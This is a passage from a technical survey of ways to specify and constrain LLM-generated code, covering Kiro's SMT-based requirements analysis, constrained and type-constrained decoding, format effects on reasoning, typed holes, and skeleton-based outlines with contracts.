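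An existing program can supply much of the specification for its own repair. Kiro's *The bug fix paradox* describes a function that deletes a value from a binary search tree, a structure that keeps smaller values to the left of each entry and larger ones to the right. The function crashes when the entry being deleted has two children and the right-hand child has no left child of its own, as happens when deleting 5 from a tree containing 5, 3 and 7. Kiro records this situation as the bug condition and adds a postcondition that, for these inputs, the function must not crash, the value must be gone and the tree must still be in order. For all other inputs, the repaired function must behave exactly as the old one did.

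Kiro runs both sets of tests before changing anything. The tests for the bug should fail, and the tests for other inputs should pass. If the bug tests don't fail in the expected way, Kiro has misdiagnosed the cause and looks again. In the example, the repair is one line. The comparison with the old program covers behaviour that nobody wrote down, which helps when an agent rewrites working code while fixing something else. But it also preserves any other bugs that users haven't reported. AWS acknowledges that the method suits logic errors better than slow performance or faults that depend on the timing of simultaneous processes.

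### Checking the requirements themselves

None of these tests would reveal contradictions between requirements before the agent started to build. In May 2026, AWS added an optional step to find them, called requirements analysis, which takes a few minutes and runs before the design. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes how it works.

A model first rewrites vague criteria. In one example, a property-management platform has five criteria for deleting a property. One requires the platform to remove the record once the owner confirms. Another requires "soft deletion", which means keeping the record in the database but hiding it. The model resolves the contradiction in favour of hiding the record, and replaces the technical term with observable behaviour: administrators can still retrieve the record, but users no longer see it. It then works backwards from a successful deletion to what might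 prevent one, and adds three criteria to cover a property with active leases, a property that doesn't exist and an owner who cancels at the last moment.

The model's rewriting settles business questions, such as whether owners may delete a property with active leases and whether to keep the record. AWS describes the rewriting as automatic and behind the scenes, so users who don't read the revised file may not notice these changes. But some rewriting is necessary for the later steps, because "The system shall implement soft deletion" would translate into a single true-or-false variable, and a solver cannot deduce anything useful from that.

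Next, a model translates the criteria into SMT-LIB, a standard language for SMT solvers. The translation declares the events, states and outputs in the criteria, and turns each criterion into an "if … then" formula. It also includes background facts, for example that a duration cannot be negative.

Models don't always translate the same sentence the same way, so Kiro detects ambiguity by sampling several translations of each criterion and having the solver compare them. Two translations are equivalent if no situation makes one true and the other false, so differences in wording or in the order of conditions don't count. But if one translation of "remove the record" means that the record no longer exists, and another means that it exists but is hidden, the solver can find a situation in which only one is true. TiCoder compares programs only on the inputs it tries, whereas the solver covers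 every situation the formulas can describe.

Kiro then measures how widely the translations spread over the groups, a quantity called semantic entropy. In the usual formula, each group's share of the translations is *p*, and the entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all groups. If ten translations all fall into one group, the entropy is 0. A split of six to four gives 0.97, and ten translations with ten different meanings give 3.32. Two adjustable thresholds determine what happens next:

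- Below the lower threshold, Kiro accepts a translation from the largest group.
- Between the thresholds, it asks the user to choose between the two leading meanings.
- Above the upper threshold, it discards the translations as unreliable, and somebody has to reword the criterion.

In the first case, Kiro can accept a misreading without asking, because the entropy is also 0 when every translation contains the same misreading. Richter and Papadakis sampled whole programs and often found that the programs shared a misreading. Translations of a single sentence might vary more than whole programs, but AWS gives no figures on this.

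In every question, option A keeps the requirement and option B changes it in a specific way. For the deleted property, A would mean that the record is gone and B that it is hidden. Users can also type their own answer or dismiss the question, according to Kiro's documentation, *Analyze Requirements*. They never see the formulas. They can also let a model choose the answers, but this defeats the purpose when the question is what the user meant.

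### An order-processing example

Once each criterion is translated, the solver checks for contradictions and for unspecified cases, which the requirements don't cover. AWS illustrates this with five rules for handling orders, reworded slightly here. In the last column, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". The variable *closed* is true if the customer has cancelled the order and received a refund.

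| Rule | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | WHEN a customer submits an order AND it is in stock, THE system SHALL fulfil it | submitted ∧ in_stock → fulfilled |
| R2 | WHEN a customer submits an order AND it is not in stock, THE system SHALL put it on backorder | submitted ∧ ¬in_stock → backordered |
| R3 | THE system SHALL NOT put any order on backorder | ¬backordered |
| R4 | WHEN a customer cancels an order, THE system SHALL refund all payments for it | cancelled → refunded |
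| R5 | WHILE an order is closed, THE system SHALL NOT fulfil it | closed → ¬fulfilled |

To find contradictions, the solver has to check situations in which the formulas' conditions are met. Checking only whether all five formulas can be true at once isn't enough, because an "if … then" formula is true whenever its condition is false. All five are therefore true if nobody submits or cancels anything.

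Suppose a customer submits an order for something that is out of stock. R2 requires a backorder and R3 forbids it, a conflict that a careful reader would probably have spotted. The solver finds that no behaviour satisfies the rules in this situation and returns the smallest set of rules responsible, R2 and R3.

The clash between R1 and R5 is harder to see. Suppose a customer cancels an order, gets a refund and then submits the same order again. Both *submitted* and *closed* are now true. If the item is in stock, R1 requires the system to fulfil the order, but R5 forbids it. If the item is out of stock, R2 and R3 clash as before. So nothing the system does with a resubmitted order can satisfy all five rules.

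To find an unspecified case, the solver searches for a situation that meets none of the conditions in R1, R2, R4 and R5. It leaves out R3, which has no condition and so doesn't describe what to do in any particular situation. One unspecified case is an order that isn't closed and that nobody has just submitted or cancelled. Perhaps the system should leave the order alone, but no rule requires that. A program that shipped goods nobody had ordered would satisfy all five rules. Kiro calls this gap incompleteness, and here the specification is also incomplete in the sense that it accepts wrong programs.

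Repairing the rules can create gaps that this search doesn't find. Suppose the user deletes R3 and limits R1 to orders that aren't closed. The contradictions disappear, but the remaining rules only forbid the system from fulfilling a resubmitted order for an item in stock, without specifying what it should do instead. The search as AWS describes it would count this case as covered because the condition of R5 is met.

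The solver can also produce examples of behaviour that the rules allow or forbid, such as shipping the unordered goods. There are usually far too many to show, so a model picks those that seem surprising given the user story, and Kiro asks the user whether each is intended.

### Unwritten knowledge and false alarms

The clash between R1 and R5 matters only if customers can resubmit a cancelled order. Many shops would create a new order instead, so *submitted* and *closed* could never both be true of the same order. The solver would still report the contradiction, because none of the five rules excludes that case. People who work in a field seldom write such facts down, because their colleagues already know them. AWS calls this knowledge the "dark matter" of requirements. Its other examples include the facts that nobody can cancel an order before submitting it and that nobody can refund a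 payment twice.

Kiro tries to fill in the missing facts by prompting a model several times and keeping the facts that recur often enough. Adding ¬(submitted ∧ closed) to the formulas would remove the false alarm, but if the shop allows resubmission, the same formula would hide a real contradiction. Accepting more background facts therefore reduces false alarms at the risk of missing real faults. AWS sees the most room for improvement in better models of each field.

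Neither AWS's post on requirements analysis nor the documentation gives the share of reported problems that are genuine, or the share of genuine problems that the analysis finds. The post says only that models appear "quite good" at rewriting and translating individual criteria, and it cites a 2024 study from MIT and Airbus that found weak evidence that language models can formalise requirements. It also cites the experiments by Larbi and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, which show that vague prompts cause errors but do not show that Kiro's analysis prevents them. A fairly simple way to measure accuracy would be to plant known contradictions and gaps in sets of requirements, then count how many the analysis finds and how many false ones it reports.

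Some of the publicity overstates what the method can do, including the headline of SiliconANGLE's launch report, *AWS Kiro accelerates software development by proving code correctness* (2026). The solver proves that certain formulas conflict, or that two translations are equivalent, but it never examines the code. According to AWS, the agent then works from the revised English. Checking the code against that English still depends on the property-based tests.

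### Evidence on spec-driven development

The independent studies here cover spec-driven development more broadly, and none tests Kiro's requirements analysis. Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried Kiro and Spec Kit in September 2025, before AWS had released either check. When she asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. For a medium-sized feature, which she never finished, Spec Kit generated so many repetitive files that she would rather have reviewed code. Spec Kit's research step once correctly described existing classes, but the agent treated the descriptions as new requirements and created the classes again.

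These are one engineer's impressions of early versions, but practitioners still report similar drawbacks. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 people, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development, and analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments. Most used specifications selectively, mainly for new features. One team on Reddit found that working from specifications took about twice as long as direct prompting and used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for). After months of use, the team could not show that the code was better. Most interviewees found that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this from improvements in the models over the same period.

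Kiro relies on people to read the requirements, and many apparently don't. In interviews by Agarwal and colleagues, most people who had used such tools but not built one read specifications only in part or had another agent review them. The researchers also examined 266 active public repositories, where 98.3% of specification files with a recorded history had a single author and bots had written 68.5% of the comments on specific lines. About 78% of specifications described how to build the software. Most of the toolmakers advise against this, and Kiro's rewriting step tries to remove such details. Only 13 of the repositories and one interviewee used Kiro, so the figures mostly describe its competitors.

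Several other studies cannot show whether specifications help. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) includes a four-month pilot of Spec Kit with 14 engineers on three web projects, but describes it as an illustration, not a controlled experiment. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) examines the records of an agent's work but has no comparison group. *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (Rosa, Moreno-Lumbreras and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment and reports no results.

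The best evidence on what a specification should contain comes from a controlled experiment with 72 people who had studied requirements engineering. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) gave each participant one of two Python tasks to complete with ChatGPT-4o: finding free meeting times or checking whether limited resources could meet a set of requests. A third of the participants could start prompting immediately. Another third first filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints and acceptance criteria. The rest first filled in a longer template that also asked for invariants, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and rules for breaking ties.

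Out of 33 hidden tests, the programs failed an average of 21.5 without a template, 19.7 with the short one and 11.4 with the long one. The short template, which is fairly close to an ordinary requirements document, made little difference. The additional headings in the long template are closer to what Kiro's rewriting step and questions are meant to supply. But people in the experiment worked out the answers themselves, and criteria added by a model might not help as much.

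The size of the effect is also uncertain. A simple comparison found a highly significant difference among the three groups. In a model that adjusted for the task, the long template roughly halved the expected failures, but the reduction was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The hidden tests also covered "plausible domain rules" that the task description didn't mention, so they partly measured how well people guessed what the researchers expected. Only one of the 72 programs passed every test. Writing more down seems to have made people less trusting of their programs. Those without a template overestimated their programs' pass rate by about 23 percentage points, while those with the long template underestimated theirs by 22.

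Cleaner wording also seems to help. In *On the Impact of Requirement Smells in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues (2026) introduced flaws into 74 requirements for four simple games and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 write the programs. Programs generally passed fewer tests when the requirements had more flaws, although clean requirements also led to faulty code. One flaw resembles the clash between R1 and R5. The original requirement for a dice game was to triple a count of 2 and halve any other even count. In the flawed version, the program must halve every even count, so it must both triple and halve a count of 2. A solver could find this contradiction, but no EARS keyword would prevent it.

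Both experiments used old models, and the form of a specification may matter less with newer ones. Thoughtworks' *GitHub Spec Kit* (April 2026) described practitioners as split between those who rely on agents' improving abilities and use little structure, and those who rely on detailed specifications. *Architecture Specs as a Capability Equalizer* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Arquimedes Canedo gave six models architecture documents in five formats, in 90 trials. The format made a large difference to the weaker models and hardly any to the strongest. If the same is true of requirements, strong models will gain little from the EARS wording itself. They would still need answers to some of the questions that the solver raises, because even a better model cannot work out whether a particular shop lets customers resubmit cancelled orders.

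## Schemas and types enforced while the model writes

TiCoder, verifiable literate programming and Kiro all check a program after a model has written it. Software can also enforce some requirements while the model writes. A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and ordinary software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Before the draw, constrained decoding removes every token that cannot lead to a valid output.

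The user decides what counts as valid by supplying a schema, a grammar or a type. A schema lists the fields of a data record and what each field may contain. Suppose a shop uses a model to turn customers' messages into records with a product name and a field called `urgent`, which must be true or false. Once the model has written `"urgent":`, the software rules out every token that could not begin `true` or `false`. Supplying the schema takes little extra work, because the program that reads the records needs a fixed format anyway. A grammar defines what is valid in a whole notation, such as SQL, and the software enforces it in the same way.

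A token is allowed if at least one valid output begins with the text so far plus that token. An allowed token's probability changes from *p* to *p*/*Z*, where *Z* is the sum of the old probabilities of all the allowed tokens, and every other token's probability becomes 0. The new probabilities therefore add up to 1. Every output that the model finishes is valid, but a model that runs out of time or tokens can still leave an incomplete output.

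Applying the rule takes some engineering because vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens, and those tokens don't line up with the symbols of a grammar. For example, a single token may contain a quotation mark and the first letters of a word. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) shows that handling this mismatch carelessly can noticeably lower accuracy, and describes a tool that enforces the grammar while interfering as little as possible with the tokens the model would normally produce.

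### How masking distorts the output

Removing tokens in this way, usually called masking, can push a model into valid outputs that it would rarely write freely. Suppose a model starts with opening A 90% of the time and opening B 10% of the time. Without masking, only 1% of the outputs starting with A would be valid, but all of those starting with B would be. Masking allows both openings because each can lead to a valid output, so the model still chooses A 90% of the time, and later masks force it into one of A's few valid endings.

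Now suppose the user lets the model write 1,000 outputs freely and keeps only the valid ones. About 900 begin with A, of which 9 are valid, and 100 begin with B, all valid. A accounts for 9 of the 109 valid outputs, or about 8%. Statisticians call this conditioning on validity. *AdapTrack* (2025) states the goal as preserving the original model's ratio of probabilities between any two valid outputs. Masking can distort this ratio by any factor. If only 0.01% of A's continuations were valid, A would begin fewer than one in a thousand of the valid outputs under conditioning, but masking would still choose it 90% of the time.

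*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the effect with Mixtral-8x7B. The researchers asked the model for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1, and without constraints it complied about 90% of the time. They then used masking to enforce a grammar that allows every five-digit string beginning with 1, but only 00000 among those beginning with 0. The share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%, because whenever the model started with 0, the grammar forced it to write 00000.

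The exact remedy is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing without constraints after that token, would produce a valid output. Masking treats every nonzero chance as 1. Computing the true chance requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is infeasible for a real model and grammar, so the proposed corrections estimate it or avoid computing it.

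### Corrections

The simplest correction is to let the model write freely and discard invalid outputs, as in the thought experiment. This is exact, and in the example it would take about nine attempts per valid output. However, *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that nothing limits the number of attempts when the grammar is strict and outputs are long. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) reduces the waste by never reusing beginnings that earlier attempts showed to be invalid.

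Park and colleagues' own method, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking and records how much probability the masks removed along each path. After one output that begins with A, this record provides evidence that most of A's continuations are invalid, so ASAp lowers A's weight for the next output. With enough samples, the probabilities converge to the right ones. The first output is no better than with ordinary masking, so someone who wants a single answer has to generate many outputs to benefit.

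*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) introduced another approach, which grows several drafts side by side. At each step, the software multiplies a draft's weight by *Z*, the total probability the model gives to next tokens that the constraint allows. Suppose nine of ten drafts begin with A and one begins with B. If the A drafts reach a step where *Z* is 0.01, their combined weight drops from 9 to 0.09, against 1 for the B draft, which brings A back to about 8% of the total. The software then copies the promising drafts and drops the others. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by estimating *Z* from a few rejected tokens instead of checking the whole vocabulary. One of its examples is a rule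 that no word may exceed five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but *Z* then collapses because completing "mortgage" would break it.

The newest correction does most of its computation in advance. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) let a model write 1,000 outputs freely for each grammar and recorded which were valid. They used these outputs to train a very small model to predict the chance of a valid ending from the candidate token and the position in the grammar, which the masking software already tracks. On SQL queries and a small language of bit operations, the resulting probabilities were four to five times closer to the correct ones than with masking. The correction added at most 25% to the running time, whereas ASAp took up to 20 times as long as masking.

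All of these methods restore the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs, which helps only to the extent that the model gives better outputs higher probability. They cannot recover correct outputs that the constraint wrongly forbids. For programming languages, these wrongly forbidden outputs are the larger problem.

### Enforcing types

A grammar can keep brackets balanced, but it can't tell whether a program has declared a variable or what kind of value the variable holds. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, examined programs that six open models wrote in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. Only 6% of the compilation errors were syntax errors. The other 94% were failed type checks, so the team built a tool that enforces types during generation. One of their examples stops in the middle of a line:

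```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

After `parseInt(num`, CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which is grammatical but doesn't compile, because `parseInt` takes text and `num` is a number. An ordinary type checker can't check the unfinished expression because it needs a complete program. The tool instead determines whether the expression can still become text by searching a network of types linked by operations. On a number, `.toString` gives a function, and calling that function returns text. The tool therefore blocks `, 10)` and allows `.toString()`, which CodeLlama then wrote.

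Checking the whole vocabulary like this took over five minutes per program. The tool instead draws one token and checks it. If the token fails, the tool sets its probability to zero and draws again. In a test with the smallest model, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. Type checking still made generation 39% slower on HumanEval and 52% slower on MBPP. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which companies selling access to closed models generally don't reveal in full. Those companies would have to build in type checking themselves, as some have done for JSON schemas.

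On average, the method cut compilation errors by 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. Enforcing syntax alone, even perfectly, would have cut them by 9% and 5%. Correctness improved much less. Pass@1 rose by 3.5% in relative terms, for instance from 79.6% to 81.8% for Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval.

Even this gain depends on how the team measured it. The tool covers only part of TypeScript, so they let each model write freely first, kept any program that compiled, and used the constraints only to replace programs that didn't. A program that doesn't compile can't pass a test, so replacing it couldn't lower the score. The constrained method also got a second attempt, which the unconstrained one didn't.

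Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the same tool from the first token on, with the same six models. Unconstrained models produced more correct programs in almost every setting. Qwen2.5 32B passed 82.3% of the HumanEval tasks without constraints and 72.3% with them. The main cause was that the tool doesn't allow a program to call a function before defining it, which TypeScript permits and models often do. In one case, Gemma 2 2B had written `is`, the start of `isPalindrome`, a function it would have defined further down. The tool blocked that name, so the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether something is not a number, and the program compiled but was wrong. In other cases the model repeated itself until time ran out.

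The tool is unsound as a specification of valid TypeScript because it rejects some correct programs. Biagiola and colleagues call this incompleteness. Of 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints, the tool would have rejected 982. Training the models to write code that the tool accepts narrowed the gap but in most cases didn't close it.

To test a sound constraint, the team used TOML, a simple format for configuration files. A full TOML grammar raised Gemma 2 2B's share of exactly right files from 31.3% to 48.1%. It barely helped Qwen2.5 32B and made no difference to Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model that seldom makes syntax errors. When the team made the grammar slightly too strict by forbidding the optional space before an equals sign, Qwen3-Coder-Next fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly because it ran out of time. Forbidding comments did no harm. Someone writing a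 constraint by hand would have trouble guessing which small omission matters, and constraining a stronger model offers less benefit to justify that risk. But the largest model tested had 80 billion parameters, and the tests used languages that models know well. Types may help more in rare languages, where compilation errors are more common.

### Giving the model the type instead

When a constraint blocks a token, the model gets no explanation and can't go back to correct an earlier line. *Generative Compilation* (2026) describes an alternative for Rust programs. It fills the gaps in a half-written program with placeholders, so the ordinary compiler can check it and return error messages while the model is still writing. This avoids having to rebuild Rust's type rules in a separate tool.

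Hazel, an experimental programming language and editor from the University of Michigan, uses types even earlier, to inform the model before it writes. Hazel treats every unfinished spot in a program as a "typed hole" and works out from the surrounding code what type of value belongs there. *Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes* (Blinn, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes using this information to choose what goes into the prompt. Its main example is an app for painting with emoji. The hole is the body of a function of type `(Model, Action) -> Model`, which takes the app's current state and a user's action and returns the new state.

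The editor looks up the definitions of `Model` and `Action`, then the definitions of any types they use, and so on down to basic types such as text and whole numbers. `Action`, for example, has five forms, including stamping an emoji on a cell and clearing the grid. The editor also lists up to ten existing functions and values that could help produce the required type. Without this information, GPT-4 invented plausible actions that the app didn't have, such as "undo".

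The team tested GPT-4 on five small apps, with 20 attempts at each. The table shows the average share of tests passed.

| Information in the prompt | Hazel | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| A one-line comment and the function's signature | 0% | 0% |
| Also the type definitions | 12% | 53% |
| Also the related functions | 48% | 73% |
| Also up to two rounds of error messages | 76% | 80% |

Searching the code for similar-looking text, a common way to fill a prompt, did much worse than selecting code by type. In Hazel it reached 18% even with error messages, partly because it kept retrieving a passage from a to-do app that also used the names `Model` and `Action`. Including the apps' entire code worked about as well as selecting by type, but these apps were tiny, and a large codebase may not fit in a prompt. Current coding agents can open the relevant files themselves, so the advantage of selecting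 by type is probably smaller now. In a typed language, the types require no extra work from the programmer, and signatures can also serve as a design document before the code exists.

### Does a fixed format harm reasoning?

Schemas have drawn a different objection, that models reason less well when they must answer in a format such as JSON. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) started the dispute with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, which tested five models on reasoning and classification tasks with and without a required format. Reasoning scores generally fell, and fell further as the format became stricter, while classification scores often held steady or rose.

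Part of the drop came from the order of the fields. On a puzzle about the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always put the `answer` field before the `reason` field. Since a model writes from left to right, it gave its answer before doing any reasoning. With a strict schema, the newer GPT-4o-mini scored 86.1% on the same puzzle, compared with 83.1% in free text. On school mathematics, it still scored slightly lower with the schema, at 91.7% compared with 94.6% in free text.

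Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated two possible causes of the loss in accuracy, the request for a format in the prompt and the masking. For six open models on mathematics, science and logic problems, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Correcting the masking could therefore recover only a minor part of the loss. Letting the model answer freely and reformat its answer in a second step recovered most of it, as did letting the model think before writing the formatted text. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) likewise has the model write a free draft before the constraints apply. A model inclined to begin with "The answer is 14" gives an opening brace a very low probability, but masking can force the brace anyway, and each forced step adds to the distortion.

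Three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) scored no worse on average when the prompt requested a format. But when Lee and colleagues enforced an XML grammar, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score dropped by 59 points, because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". It did not do this with a JSON schema, probably because its training had concentrated on JSON.

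Other results are also mixed. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites an experiment in which enforcing a schema made every output valid but lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 points, and a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that constraints most hurt models with under three billion parameters, which may need to write out intermediate steps that a rigid schema doesn't allow. The disagreement seems smaller after accounting for model size and field order. A capable recent model that can reason before filling in the schema seems to lose little accuracy with JSON, but there is a real risk of losing accuracy with a small model or a format the model has rarely seen. These experiments concern formats that only affect presentation, and Lee and colleagues warn against applying the results to code, where a constraint can rule out actual errors.

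### What a type cannot say

A record can satisfy its schema and still be false. If a customer writes that a kettle has caught fire and the model sets `urgent` to false, the record is valid under the shop's schema but wrong. The same is true of programs. In Biagiola and colleagues' experiments, Gemma 2 27B wrote programs for HumanEval without constraints, at the least random setting. Of these, 98.3% compiled but only 70.4% passed the tests, so more than a quarter satisfied the type checker but computed something wrong.

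One of Mündler and colleagues' successful examples shows how little a type requires. The task was to find the largest divisor of a number *n* that is smaller than *n*. DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a loop that counts down from *n* − 1 and returns the first divisor it finds. This doesn't compile, because the function must return a number and the loop may end without finding one, as it does when *n* is 1. With type constraints, the model had to add another statement, and it added `return 1`. The type would also have allowed `return 0` or `return -7`. The request doesn't specify a result for this case, since 1 has no smaller positive divisor, and the type forced the model to return a number without determining which one. The better solution is probably to require that *n* be greater than 1, but TypeScript's ordinary number type cannot express that precondition.

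## Code outlines with types and contracts

The types discussed so far describe single values, but types can also help to fix the plan of a whole program. The programmer writes down the data types, the modules and the signature of every function, attaches contracts, and leaves the function bodies to an agent. Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026), in *Skeleton Coding*, a paper from Amazon Web Services, call such an outline a skeleton. This one is a simplified version of their template for a library that lends books:

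```python
class Library:
    _available: dict[str, int]
    _on_loan: dict[str, int]

    def lend(self, title: str, copies: int) -> bool:
        """WHEN the call returns True, it SHALL reduce
        _available[title] by copies.
        WHEN the call returns False, it SHALL leave
        all copy counts unchanged."""
        ...
```

The three dots stand for the body the agent must write, and the contract is written in EARS sentences like Kiro's. An outline can also contain invariants that span several functions. One for this library is that the available and lent copies of each title must add up to the copies the library owns. Without this invariant, a version of `lend` that takes two copies off the shelf and never records them as lent would satisfy the contract.

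### Why fix the structure

Spec-driven development usually separates what the program should do, which a person decides, from how it does it, which the agent decides. William Swartout and Robert Balzer objected to this kind of separation in 1982, in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*. Golatkar and colleagues add that the separation can greatly increase the user's work, because the number of tests needed to specify a program depends on how the agent builds it, which the user doesn't know beforehand.

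Their example is NumPy, Python's standard library for numerical arrays. NumPy stores an array as a block of memory plus a few numbers that describe how to read it (van der Walt, Colbert and Varoquaux, *The NumPy array*, 2011). These include the strides, the numbers of bytes to skip to reach the next row and the next column. A 3×3 array `x` that contains the numbers 0 to 8 and uses 8 bytes for each has strides of 24 and 8, so the entry in row *i* and column *j*, counting from 0, is 24*i* + 8*j* bytes from the start. For example, the 5 in row 1, column 2 is 40 bytes from the start. NumPy can select every second row and column without copying any data by doubling the strides to 48 and 16. It swaps rows and columns by exchanging the two strides.

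Because the selection and `x` share memory, writing 100 into the corner of the selection also changes `x`. An agent that stored arrays as lists of lists would probably copy the numbers, and its selections would look right until somebody wrote to one. A user could test for this, but would have to think of each case, including writing to a selection from a selection and writing to one with its rows and columns swapped. A single line in the outline that requires strided views covers all these cases.

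Golatkar and colleagues go further and argue that no end-to-end test (one that runs the whole program and looks only at its output) can express this design choice. That is true of the design itself, since a program could copy the numbers, pass on every write, and produce the same output. But end-to-end tests can still detect many consequences of a wrong design, including the one with the 100.

### Program sketching

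The idea that a person writes the structure and a machine fills in the rest is older than language models. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues described program sketching in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* in 2006. The programmer writes a partial program and a separate specification, and a tool called a synthesizer completes the program. In their language, Sketch, two question marks stand for a missing constant. Solar-Lezama, in *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis*, a 2009 overview, gives this small example:

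```c
int bar(int x) {
    int t = x * ??;
    assert t == x + x;
    return t;
}
```

The synthesizer starts with one random input. If that input is 0, any constant works, and the synthesizer might propose 5. A checker then searches for an input that breaks the assertion and might return 1, since 1 × 5 is not 1 + 1. The synthesizer now needs a constant that works for both 0 and 1, and only 2 does. The checker finds no counterexample for 2, so the search ends.

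Other notation lets the programmer offer a choice of expressions or leave the order of statements open. Given a sketch of a loop that reverses a linked list, the tool found the missing details in less than a minute, but it guaranteed the result only for lists of fewer than four items. Programmers had to spell out the possible choices, and Solar-Lezama found that they easily forgot one that the solution needed. A sketch with no solution could also be harder to debug than an ordinary program, Solar-Lezama found.

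A language model can write a whole function body without a list of choices, which makes the outline much easier to write. However, an agent's code usually has to pass only tests, not an exhaustive check. Some newer systems keep more of the original method. In *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026), a coding agent writes the sketch for a game character's behaviour, and an exhaustive search fills its one hole. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) keeps the counterexamples. Each counterexample that an expert accepts records a rule for future repairs to preserve and a bad repair that the checks must reject.

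### How many tests a design needs

Two designs can allow the same number of programs but need very different numbers of tests. A theorem by Golatkar and colleagues shows this with a program that reads *d* bits and reports whether the number of 1s is odd. Design A computes the right answer but may contain a special case that gives the wrong answer for one input other than all zeros. Design B counts the 1s but may skip some of the bits. When *d* is 10, each design allows 1,024 programs, only one of which is correct.

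Under design B, ten tests are enough. Each has a 1 in a single position and fails if the program skips that position. Under design A, a test eliminates a faulty program only if it uses that program's special input, so the user needs 1,023 tests. The same ten tests would leave 1,014 candidates under A. If the agent were equally likely to write any program from either design, those ten tests would make it more likely to use design A, because nearly all the programs that pass belong to A.

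Unlike this agent, a real language model would hardly ever put one arbitrary exception into such a simple function. So although the theorem proves that a gap of this size is possible, it doesn't predict how many tests an ordinary project needs.

Another theorem concerns faults hidden by the output, as can happen in a chain of *n* stages. Each stage reads one new input bit and one bit from the stage before it, then passes one bit on. The user sees only the last bit and wants it to be 0 for every input. A faulty chain might work like a combination lock, where each stage passes on a 1 only if its own bit and all earlier bits match a secret combination, so the output is 1 only for that combination. Ten stages allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and ruling out a lock takes that many end-to-end tests. If half of the agent's programs are correct and the rest are locks with random combinations, a user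 who tolerates a 10% risk of a wrong program still needs 911 tests.

With the outline, the user can test each stage separately. Each stage has only four possible pairs of input bits, so 4*n* local tests, here 40, are enough to determine how the whole chain behaves.

The size of the advantage depends on the chain. If every stage passes on any change in the bit it receives, no later stage can mask an error, and *n* + 1 end-to-end tests determine the output for every input. A ten-stage chain then needs only 11 end-to-end tests, compared with 40 local ones. Local tests also require the user to know what each stage should do. Many different chains output 0 for every input, and tests that fully determine each stage reject all but one of them, so such a specification is unsound for a user who cares only about the output.

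Some requirements, such as readability, don't affect a program's output. If only 30% of the programs with the right behaviour are readable, adding more tests cannot raise the chance of getting a readable one above 30%. An outline can raise that chance, for instance by dividing the work among small functions.

### Checking one function at a time

Contracts on separate functions also reduce the work of retrying. Suppose a program has ten functions, the model meets each contract half the time, and a verifier can detect when it does. Regenerating the whole program until every function passes takes 1,024 attempts on average. Regenerating each function separately takes an average of two attempts per function, or 20 function-sized attempts in total. In general, a function that the model gets right with probability α takes 1/α attempts on average. The expected number of attempts is the product of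 these averages if the whole program is regenerated each time, and their sum if functions are regenerated separately. Coding agents already tend to keep the parts that work, so few users would face the full 1,024 attempts.

This calculation assumes contracts that a program can check. Golatkar and colleagues used informal ones in their experiments, which the agent itself or a second model judged. Suppose the judge accepts every correct function but also a share ε of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted function is right is then

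α / (α + (1 − α)ε).

If the model gets a function right 60% of the time and the judge accepts 20% of the wrong ones, the chance that an accepted function is correct is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 0.88. That may be good enough for one function, but the chance that ten accepted functions are all correct is only about 29%.

Part of ε comes from the wording of the contract. The contract for `lend` above permits a library that refuses every loan, because a function that always returns False and changes nothing satisfies it. If the wording permits one in ten of the wrong functions, even a judge that makes no mistakes has an ε of 0.1, and the chance that all ten functions are right is about 52%. These figures also assume that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge misreads a term in the same way as the coding model, it could accept the same error in every function that uses that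 term.

### Seven kinds of specification

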